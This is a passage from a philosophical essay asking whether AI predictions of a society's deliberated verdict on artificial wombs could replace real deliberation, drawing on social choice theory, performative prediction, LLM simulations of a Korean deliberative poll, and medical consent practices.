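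Levine and colleagues consider actual bargaining "particularly crucial" in novel situations that involve many parties and require a definitive agreement, which describes artificial gestation very well. But their formula counts only benefits and costs. Real negotiation is worth the considerable resources it takes when it gets closer to the ideal agreement, so if simulations became equally accurate and still took fewer resources, the formula would favor them. Actual deliberation would still be preferable to perfect forecasts under this formula only if people gained something from taking part.

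### When majorities endorse grave wrongs

Realists object that deliberation cannot make a grave wrong right. In the twentieth century, elected legislatures in the United States and Scandinavia authorised the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit to have children. The laws often had respectable scientific and political support. An AI that accurately predicted these laws would have predicted an injustice, and the legislative debates did not make the laws any less unjust.

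Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a version of this worry about AI in *Position*. They argue that if the parties to a contractualist process hold bad enough values, the process may endorse those values. They would therefore give AI systems a minimum standard that no preference or agreement can override. In their view, systems should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful.

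The sterilisation laws show how hard it is to write such a floor. A doctor could have carried them out competently and honestly, and a requirement to obey the law would hardly have prevented it. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that a statute can be unjust but treat this as a separate problem. A floor that clearly excluded compulsory sterilisation would need more moral content, such as a right to have children, and people who disagree about artificial wombs may also disagree about what that right includes.

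Constructivists answer that a procedure has to meet certain conditions. Habermas requires that nobody with a relevant contribution is shut out, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no one is coerced. The people facing sterilisation had no such hearing. Onora O'Neill, another constructivist, argues that people cannot coherently share principles that would destroy the agency of some of them, which rules out coercion and deception. James Lenman starts from ideas close to Street's but rejects her conclusion about Caligula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks shared deliberation in a community over time has to rule out torture for fun, however coherent the torturer's own values are.

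This reply deals with the sterilisation laws, but the procedure it uses to condemn them is one that nobody has carried out, because no parliament has ever fully met Habermas's conditions. A realist can also ask where the conditions come from. If a procedure fails because it is wrong to exclude people, then at least one moral truth does not depend on a procedure. Rawls in effect accepted this when he built the freedom and equality of citizens into his starting point. Habermas rejects this because he regards his conditions as rules that anyone who argues has to presuppose, not as moral duties. It is doubtful that these rules require including everyone affected. A legislator in the 1930s could argue sincerely with his colleagues without noticing any inconsistency in excluding the patients.

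### Cut-off dates and basic wrongs

Rawls offers a middle view for ordinary legislation. He concedes that asking what ideal legislators would enact often gives no single answer, and that several laws may be equally just. For these cases he proposes "quasi-pure procedural justice", under which a law is just if it falls within the range that justice permits and the legislature has actually enacted it in a way that a just constitution authorises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about speed limits, which give drivers a new reason to slow down because of where they came from.

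Applied to artificial gestation, this would mean that selling babies, or removing a fetus from a woman against her will to put it in a machine, is wrong whatever Parliament decides. Parliament would make the answers to questions about inspections, licence conditions and the last week in which the machine may be switched off. The clinic fire could then move that limit from week 21 to week 20 without changing the foundations of morality.

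On the middle view, an AI forecast has a modest role. Under Rawls's formula, Parliament must enact the limit, so a prediction that it would choose week 21 does not make week 21 the limit. But the enactment need not follow a dozen years of argument. Ministers could publish the forecast and ask Parliament to vote on it the same day. And if every week between 18 and 24 is equally just, there is little moral reason to spend years choosing among them.

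People would disagree about which questions belong in the permitted range. For someone who believes that a fetus has a full right to life from the start, the cut-off week is a fundamental question. A woman who cannot carry a pregnancy might think that banning the machine would be a basic wrong, while others would consider a ban well within Parliament's discretion. Most of what makes artificial gestation difficult concerns these disputed questions, and even to say that Parliament has a range of options to choose from is to take a side.

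## What a prediction of a society's verdict would have to predict

An AI might predict which cut-off week Parliament would choose for artificial wombs, whether Parliament makes that week the right one by choosing it or discovers that it is right. The case for replacement assumes that such predictions are accurate, but it is not obvious what they would have to match. An election forecast is accurate if it matches the result of one vote, held on a known date under known rules. A dozen years of argument about artificial gestation has no fixed end date or rules, and publishing a forecast of its outcome could change that outcome.

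### One set of opinions, several verdicts

Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Suppose that a is open access to artificial wombs, b is a licence only for women who cannot safely carry a child, and c is a ban.

If each voter names only a first choice, open access wins. The Borda count, another common method, gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last.

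| Option | First choices | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Open access (a) | 4 | 4×2 = 8 |
| Restricted licence (b) | 2 | 4×1 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 9 |
| Ban (c) | 1 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |

The licence now wins by 9 to 8. Both results are defensible, since a majority ranks open access first, but three of the seven voters rank it last and nobody ranks the licence last. Even an AI that knew all seven voters' minds perfectly could not predict the group's decision without knowing how the group would count the votes.

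The verdict also depends on which options are on the ballot. If the organisers leave off the ban, the Borda count gives open access 4 points and the licence 3, so removing the least popular option changes the winner.

Even under simple majority voting, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs. The first prefers open access, then the licence, then a ban. The second prefers the licence, then a ban, then open access. The third wants a ban but thinks that if some women may use the machine, all should, so it ranks open access second and the licence last. Two of the three blocs then prefer open access to the licence, the licence to a ban, and a ban to open access, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. If MPs vote sincerely on two of the options and then put the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets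 the order of the votes can choose which option becomes law.

People's preferences can also depend on how they express them. Revel and Pénigaud point out that secret and public voting may produce different results, and that both have merits. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, while openness makes them accountable. An MP might support artificial wombs in a secret ballot but oppose them if constituents could see the vote.

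A prediction must also specify when society will reach its verdict. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly when the Japanese government held a deliberative poll on it in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Anyone predicting in 2010 what Japan would decide about nuclear power would have needed to know whether the decision would come before or after an unexpected disaster.

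Whoever chooses the procedure for the AI to predict has therefore made part of the decision. The natural choice is the country's existing procedure. It settles how votes count, but not when Parliament votes, what the bill says or which amendments come first, and ministers control much of that. Real verdicts depend on the same choices, so a defender of replacement can fairly say that a forecast is no more arbitrary than a law. But people can contest a real procedure while it is under way. In 2015 MPs complained about the 90-minute debate on mitochondrial donation, and the Lords voted on whether to wait for a joint committee. An official choosing the settings for a simulation would face no such resistance unless the law provided for it.

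Forecasting the results of several procedures at once would help. In the seven-voter example, the ban on artificial wombs loses under either method, so a prediction that the group would not ban them holds whichever method it uses. But procedures are most likely to disagree on closely contested questions, which are the ones a government would most want forecast.

### Predictions that make themselves true

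In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples of this feedback. Drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. A video site prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to click on them.

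Two papers in 1954 showed that a forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls. Let s be the announced share of support for licensing artificial wombs, and f(s) the share who actually support it after hearing the announcement. Actual support cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so f(s) − s is zero or more when s is 0% and zero or less when s is 100%. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some value of s, and a forecast of that share comes true. Votes come in whole numbers, so f cannot be truly continuous, but in a country of millions the gaps are tiny.

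Suppose f(s) = 0.3 + 0.5s, so that each extra point of announced support adds half a point of actual support. Announcing 50% produces 55%, and announcing 70% produces 65%. Setting s = 0.3 + 0.5s gives s = 0.6, so an announcement of 60% comes true.

Now suppose that only 48% would have supported the licence if nobody had published a forecast. A forecast of 48% is correct as long as it stays unpublished. Publishing it raises support to 54%, and the licence passes instead of failing as forecast. The 60% forecast is also correct, but only because people heard it, so the two accurate forecasts predict opposite verdicts.

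If a prediction replaces society's own decision, the 48% figure seems to be the right one, since a predicted verdict is the one society would reach by itself, and no later vote could contradict it. Milder uses are more difficult. If ministers publish a forecast to inform the debate, or license a few clinics based on it, people hear it before they decide, and it could change their verdict. A good record with sealed forecasts would not establish how accurate published ones would be.

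#### When the forecaster picks the winner

There can be more than one self-confirming forecast. Suppose people respond more strongly when the contest looks close:

- f(s) = 0.1 + 0.5s, for s up to 0.4
- f(s) = 2s − 0.5, for s between 0.4 and 0.6
- f(s) = 0.4 + 0.5s, for s above 0.6

The pieces of f meet, so f is continuous, and announcements of 20%, 50% and 80% all come true. The country rejects artificial wombs if the forecaster announces 20% and licenses them if the forecaster announces 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, but the forecaster would in effect have selected the verdict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because the forecaster succeeds by influencing people instead of by understanding them.

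A pollster could sway the verdict by accident. If the pollster announces 51% support and keeps publishing the new level, the figures go 52%, 54%, 58%, 66% and on towards 80%. If the first figure is 49%, they go 48%, 46%, 42%, 34% and on towards 20%.

Paying forecasters for accuracy may not help. Strictly proper scoring rules normally give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under any such rule, a forecaster can sometimes score best with a prediction that does not confirm itself. Suppose that announcing a probability p that Parliament will license the machine makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The self-confirming announcement is again 60%. Under a common rule, the penalty is the squared gap between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the licence passes and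 0 if it fails. The expected penalty is 0.30 − 0.1p, which is 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.20 for announcing certainty. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing that the licence is sure to pass, although its true chance is then only 80%.

How strongly people respond to forecasts in practice is uncertain. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining, and found no sign of sympathy votes for parties losing ground. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers differ over the strength of both effects. A continuous f like this one can have several self-confirming values only if, somewhere in the range, an extra point of announced support wins more than a point of actual support, as it does here between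 40% and 60%. Evidence that people lean towards winners does not show an effect that strong. The effect might be stronger on a new moral question, where few people have a settled view, but that is a guess.

A forecaster may not be able to find a prediction that confirms itself. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know f, including how far people will believe the announcement. If f jumps, there may be no such prediction. For example, every announcement will be wrong if support is 55% whenever the announced figure is below 50%, but drops to 45% once the figure reaches 50% because supporters relax and stop campaigning.

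Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that even with jumps, forecasters can match outcomes on average if they may choose among predictions at random. But the method relies on data from many trials, and a country reaches its first verdict on artificial gestation only once. Perdomo also showed that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

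### Asking a sample of the public to deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to estimate what the public would think about an issue after deliberating on it. Organisers survey some members of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question rival experts and politicians. They then survey the participants again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *What is Deliberative Polling®?* that more than 150 of these polls have been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

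Opinions can change a lot. In a South Korean poll on electoral reform, support for filling more seats by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (*National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*). In Sofia in 2007, agreement that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%.

The Lab describes the changes as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. Revel and Pénigaud observe that this is a prediction about a hypothetical public. Nobody can check it directly, because the rest of the public does not take part in the deliberation. It also covers only the options the organisers put to the sample. Still, it has a large advantage over a simulation, because real people do the deliberating and the organisers do not need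 a theory of how people change their minds.

#### The Shin-Kori reactors

South Korea's President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 promising to end nuclear power, and halted work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Critics complained about the money already spent, and Moon put the question to a deliberative poll. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, organisers surveyed 20,000 people and selected 500 of the 5,981 who were interested in taking part. The 471 who finished had a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures to study. Half the copies of the sourcebook presented the two sides' chapters in reverse order, in case the order influenced readers. After about a month, the participants met for three days. In the end, 59.5% favoured resuming construction, and Moon accepted their recommendation.

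But 53.2% of the same people wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, notes that Japanese media reported the poll as a public rejection of Moon's anti-nuclear policy, although most participants favoured its general direction. Even a perfect forecast of the panel's answers could have been reported as either rejection of the policy or support for it.

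### Six models against the real panel

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether language models could reproduce the Shin-Kori poll. They built 498 agents from real survey records, sampled to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a control called a "sealed monologue", each agent saw only its own earlier remarks.

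The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, leaving out anyone undecided.

| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
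| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Support for construction on the real panel stayed at about 59% through its three days of discussion. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, so a government that had replaced the panel with any of them would have got the opposite verdict. Their final figures for support were 10 to 29 points too low. A forecast that the panel's first answers would not change would have been off by about two points. The same assumption would have failed badly on electoral reform, so a useful forecaster has to know when opinion will move.

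Opinions within the panel also shifted a good deal, even though the panel's percentage stayed steady. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end, and Isozaki reports that most of those who began undecided ended up favouring the resumption of construction.

The agents' views changed almost as much without discussion. Depending on the model, 14% to 35% of agents changed their answer between reading the summaries and the end of the debate, compared with 12% to 35% in the monologues. The final percentages in the two conditions were never more than nine points apart. Someone reading a transcript of the debates could therefore attribute the changes to persuasion when many of them would have happened anyway.

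In another test, the researchers showed agents an argument against their own position and varied only its supposed source. Among the GPT-6-sol agents, 75% switched sides when the researchers gave no source, 34% when they attributed the argument to an expert, 18% when they attributed it to another participant, and 93% when they presented it as the agent's own last remark. These agents gave little weight to one another's views.

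All six models correctly named the real outcome when the researchers asked about it directly, so ignorance of it does not explain their errors. Giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result. Telling the agents their real counterparts' initial views brought the final figures closer, to between 43% and 54%, but mainly because the agents took the side the researchers gave them.

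The models were better at comparing groups than at estimating each group's support. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models picked the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 cases, although their estimates for particular groups were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) found a different distortion by replaying 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each given a real participant's initial answer. The agents reached full agreement about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap remained when Shao compared groups with similar participation. A logic puzzle is very different from a moral dispute, but a simulator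 that exaggerates agreement would be a poor guide to whether a country would settle its differences over artificial wombs.

### What better models could fix

The Shin-Kori test limited the models in some ways. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, gave them only five facts about each person, and used three short rounds of debate instead of three days of presentations and questions. Better models with richer information might start with opinions closer to people's real ones and respond more realistically to arguments.

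The agents might also become less alike. In a separate comparison with a Korean environmental survey, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol agents with matching profiles did so 46% to 47% of the time. These are ordinary engineering problems, and researchers could measure progress by comparing new systems with further deliberative polls.

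Predicting those polls correctly would still be easier than predicting the verdict on artificial gestation. The organisers of the Shin-Kori panel chose its one main question, the two possible answers and the closing date. A better model could predict the result of each possible procedure, but those predictions would not establish which procedure ought to count in a given country. And if a forecast of 20% and a forecast of 80% would each come true once announced, accuracy alone would give no reason to choose one over the other.

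The verdict will also depend on events that have not happened yet. A clinic might have a fatal accident, or a popular politician might have a child by artificial gestation. The best possible forecast might be a 70% chance that the country would license the machine and a 30% chance that it would ban it. Even if those odds were right, a government that always adopted the more likely verdict in such cases would impose the wrong one three times in ten. A minister who licensed the machine could truthfully tell opponents only that the country would probably have chosen to license it.

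## Presumed and hypothetical consent

A minister who says the country would probably have agreed is using a kind of reasoning common in medicine. Hospitals treat unconscious strangers, and several countries take organs from people who never signed up as donors, partly because those people would probably have consented. If predicted consent can justify surgery, someone who defends replacing public decisions with predictions could ask why it cannot justify rules on artificial gestation.

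Actual consent is agreement someone expresses, as when a patient signs a form before an operation. Tacit consent is also real agreement, but people give it through conduct. A boxer who climbs into the ring has agreed to let his opponent punch him. Presumed consent treats a person as having agreed because they did not object or probably would agree. Wales, for example, treats most adults who die without recording a decision as willing organ donors. Hypothetical consent is agreement a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. An unconscious patient has not agreed to a blood transfusion, but she might if she were awake.

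Actual and tacit consent are acts, like promising, so a prediction cannot create them. Predictions might, however, help support a claim of presumed or hypothetical consent.

### Unconscious patients

When a patient arrives unconscious and bleeding, a doctor looks for any sign of what the patient wanted, such as a card refusing blood. If there is none and delay would be dangerous, the doctor does what is urgent and leaves other decisions until the patient wakes up.

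When an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion that is also good for her, it is hard to tell how much her predicted consent matters. To separate consent from benefit, Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Survival would be just as good for her. Enoch is unsure whether doctors should let her die, but he is sure that the cases differ morally. The natural explanation is that the first patient would have agreed and the second would have refused.

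### Organ donation in Wales and Spain

About 90% of the British public supported organ donation, but only 40% had registered as donors, according to *If I donate my organs it's a gift*. Opt-out laws are meant to close that gap by treating people who don't object as having consented. *Family attitudes, actions, decisions and experiences following implementation of deemed consent* explains that the family is consulted under a "soft" opt-out but not under a "hard" one. Wales's soft opt-out took effect in December 2015.

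*Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports an overall consent rate of 61% among all 205 potential donors in Wales in the 18 months after the soft opt-out law took effect, compared with roughly half in the years before. But the rate in the rest of the United Kingdom, which still had opt-in systems, also rose, from 58.6% to 63.1%, so the law may not explain the Welsh increase. *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’* gives a different account of the early period, in which family consent fell and family overrides rose shortly after the change, followed by more donors and transplants by 2018/19.

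In 46 of the 205 cases, the person had left no decision and the law deemed them to have consented. Even so, the consent rate in these cases was only about 61% (28 of 46). In practice, consent depended heavily on a conversation with the family.

Spain also has an opt-out law, and its consent rate is between 80% and 85%. Spanish doctors ask the family too, so that figure reflects families' answers as well as the legal presumption. Spain's hospitals have specially trained transplant coordinators, who may be responsible for much of the high rate. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* cites an international review in which opt-out systems tended to increase donation, but notes that some clinicians and researchers doubt the benefits.

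Some people object to the presumption itself, even if the same kidney would have reached the same patient with the donor's explicit consent. The title of the study on public support comes from a remark that organs are a gift if the donor gives them, but "if you take them it’s theft". A citizen might make the same complaint about predicted rules, even if she would have voted for them.

### How well relatives predict

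Most US states ask relatives to decide for patients who can no longer make their own decisions and have not named someone to make them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if they themselves would prefer something else.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler describe their review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The review covered 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates, the people who decide for them, to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand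 did not improve accuracy.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 79% of the time for their current health but only 58% of the time for dementia, which required patients to imagine a very different life. This is a discouraging sign for predicting opinions about something as unfamiliar as artificial gestation.

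High accuracy can also be misleading. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug for strokes. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of pairs who agree, and e is the share who would agree by chance, given how often each group says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both groups said yes 97.5% of the time, so e is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and kappa is only 0.18. A system that forecast society's verdicts could likewise have an impressive record if most of the test questions were easy.

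Shalowitz and colleagues mention reasons to let relatives decide even if they are wrong about a third of the time. These include respect for the family's place in the patient's life and the comfort that deciding may bring. They also raise a question very close to the one about replacement when they ask what matters more, "which treatment decisions get made, or who makes them?"

### Patient preference predictors

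Shalowitz and colleagues compared the predictions of relatives acting as surrogates with those of a crude statistical rule. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts a refusal. It ignores everything else about the patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

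Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a better predictor in 2014. They wanted large surveys linking treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Critics objected that predicting someone's wishes from their demographic group does not respect them as an individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model trained on data about the particular patient. The same group defends the idea further in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

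Researchers have begun to test such systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three of its models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, but the best was right only 70.6% of the time.

Language models have scored as well or better on artificial data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients to GPT-4, which correctly predicted 70.5% of the patients' other choices. In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted 80% of choices about kidney transplants after seeing five earlier choices by the same synthetic patient. Every question had two options, so guessing would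 get about half right. The researchers generated these patients from the answers of real people, who may be less consistent. But GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones could well do better. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

These tests cannot establish what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ask her, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Preferences may also change while people think about a decision. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a small study, 15 people worked through five rounds of scenarios to train an AI agent that could decide for them, and nine changed at least one preference. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life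 preferences unpredictably.

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and want relatives and clinicians to remain responsible for the decision. Surrogates seem to want much the same. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 surrogates interviewed supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. So even when a prediction concerns one patient's own treatment and nobody can ask her, supporters of the predictor mostly treat it as advice.

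### Emergency research and the community

Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed some experiments on patients who cannot consent. According to *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, the patients must be in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and there must be too little time to get consent from a patient's representative before the experimental treatment has to start. The trial compares sedatives for patients who urgently need a breathing tube.

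Researchers must first consult representatives of the community the patients will come from. *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* explains that an ethics board must consider the community's views before it waives consent. The researchers must also publicise the study's risks and benefits, and they should still try to reach each patient's representative.

Community consultation is the closest precedent for treating a community's attitude as relevant when its members cannot speak for themselves. But *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* states that consultation is neither community consent nor a proxy for it. People at a public meeting in March cannot consent for a neighbour who collapses in April. Their support helps the board judge the study, but the board remains responsible for approving it.

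The reason for requiring a real consultation is less clear. According to *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, regulators never clearly defined the purpose of consultation, and researchers have suggested that it builds trust and discourages studies the public would dislike. An accurate forecast of the meeting could show the board what residents would say and discourage unpopular studies. It would probably build less trust, because residents would never have questioned the researchers. The precedent therefore gives the argument from procedural legitimacy only limited support, because the rule's purpose is so unclear.

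### Dworkin's objection

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why principles that people would choose in Rawls's imagined meeting should bind anyone who never attended it. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual agreement can oblige people to keep a bargain that turns out badly, but without one, only the bargain's merits can justify holding them to it.

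Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, he would certainly have accepted a rule that players abandon the hand if the deck is short. That shows the rule is fair, but he should follow it because it is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds no further reason. Likewise, if the predicted rules on artificial gestation are sensible, ministers can defend them on that ground. On Dworkin's view, telling opponents that they would have agreed gives them no further reason to comply.

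When a person would have consented also matters. Dworkin imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, because he is no longer willing to sell at that price.

He makes an exception for the unconscious patient. If she was already inclined to accept a transfusion when the doctor gave it, she lost nothing by not being asked. A forecast of society's verdict could meet this condition for citizens who already hold the predicted opinion, but not for a nurse who would come to hold it only after ten years of argument. Ministers would be holding her today to an agreement she would not make until later.

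### Enoch's reply

Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent is not a weaker form of actual consent, but he thinks it can still matter. He first answers the worry that only the reasons behind the consent matter. The unconscious patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whichever reason she has, then her predicted consent best explains why treatment is permissible.

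Enoch then compares the unconscious Christian Scientist with an unconscious patient who is terrified of needles. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. Her faith is central to who she is, while the other patient may regard his fear as a nuisance and wish to be rid of it. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter when it reflects a person's deep commitments, because ignoring those commitments is a kind of assault on the self.

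Earp and colleagues likewise want their predictor to identify a patient's deeper values and disregard a morbid fear of needles. A forecast of a national verdict, however, would have to account for every panic and passing mood that would influence the real vote, so an accurate forecast might not reflect anybody's deeper values.

Enoch also distinguishes two reasons for caring about autonomy. One is non-alienation, which means living in line with one's deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide. If his daughter withholds the salt at dinner for his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she overrides a decision that belongs to him. Acting on hypothetical consent can sometimes protect people from alienation, but it cannot respect their sovereignty, which depends on what they actually decide.

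Enoch thinks that sovereignty is of the utmost importance in politics, and that a dictatorship that matched everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He adds that Estlund's normative consent is especially vulnerable to the worry that the underlying reasons alone justify the authority, and the consent adds nothing.

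The analogy between salt and politics is the weakest part of Enoch's case against replacement. He alone decides how much salt he eats, but no citizen alone decides what the law is. The analogy will not persuade someone who doubts that millions of people can be sovereign together. It is more persuasive to people who already accept something like Lovett and Zuehl's joint authorship.

### Applying the medical conditions to a society

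The medical practices rely on different combinations of four conditions.

| Practice | Can anyone ask the person? | Is waiting costly? | Can the person refuse? | Is it for the person's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency transfusion | No | Yes, often within minutes | Only in advance | Yes |
| Relatives' decisions | No longer | Often | Only in advance | Usually |
| Opt-out organ donation | Not after death | Yes | In advance, and the family may object | No, it helps others |
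| Emergency research | No | Yes | Sometimes, through a representative | Partly |
| Replacing society's verdict | Usually | Sometimes | Not individually | Partly, but it binds others |

No practice needs to meet all four conditions. Organ donation does the donor no medical good, but anyone can opt out during their lifetime, and families have a say. Replacing a society's verdict with an AI prediction is unusual because it has trouble meeting any of the four conditions.

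A government can usually ask its citizens what they want, unlike a doctor whose patient is unconscious. It cannot yet ask the better-informed public that would exist after a dozen years of debate, but the country can become that public by having the debate. Enoch gives the example of a stranger about to step onto an unsafe bridge, whom he cannot warn because they share no language. He may hold her back because she would agree if she knew the danger, but once an interpreter arrives, the choice is hers. The example supports acting on a prediction for a while, but not cancelling the debate. Nobody can ask the children whom the machines would gestate, and a forecast of how adults would vote is poor evidence of what those children would want.

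Waiting does harm in both cases, and women with dangerous pregnancies would suffer much of it. But a bleeding patient may have only minutes, while a parliament that wanted a quicker answer could shorten its debate.

The option to refuse is harder to reproduce when a verdict applies to a whole society. A person can opt out of organ donation without affecting anyone else's choice. A nurse can refuse to work with artificial wombs, but she would still live in a country that licenses them, and a woman who needed one could not opt out of a ban. The government could instead cancel a predicted verdict if enough people objected within six months, and count everyone else's silence as agreement. But silence may be poor evidence of what people think, since many people in Britain who supported organ donation had never got round to joining the donor register.

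Presumed consent is harder to apply to a society than to a patient, because a doctor predicts only what one patient would accept for herself. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the country would vote 55% to 45% to license artificial wombs. The forecast cannot show that the 45% would have consented to the rule, since it predicts that they would vote against it. After a real vote, the government can tell them that they took part and lost. If it adopts the forecast instead, it would have to claim that they would at least have agreed to let forecasts settle the matter, which it could check by asking them.

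## Courts that overrule majorities as a comparison for AI

Asking people what they want achieves little if someone else can overrule them. Judges in the United States and many other countries can overturn laws passed by elected legislatures, so their record is a useful guide to what might happen if an AI could overturn a verdict a society had already reached.

Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, described the problem of justifying why unelected judges can overturn the decisions of elected majorities in his 1962 book *The Least Dangerous Branch*. It became known as the counter-majoritarian difficulty. *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* quotes his view that judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, is "a counter-majoritarian force in our system" and a "deviant institution". An AI that overturned a public verdict would face the same difficulty, since nobody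 would have elected it.

Bickel still wanted judges to have this power. The legal scholar Barry Friedman explains in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium* that Bickel thought justices who never face election could identify a society's enduring values and teach them to the public. Bickel also wanted the Supreme Court to avoid a question if the future was unclear or the public was not ready for the answer. Friedman objects that this doesn't solve the difficulty, because if being unaccountable is damning in a democracy, unaccountable judges are the last people who should enforce its fundamental values.

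### Two grounds for an override

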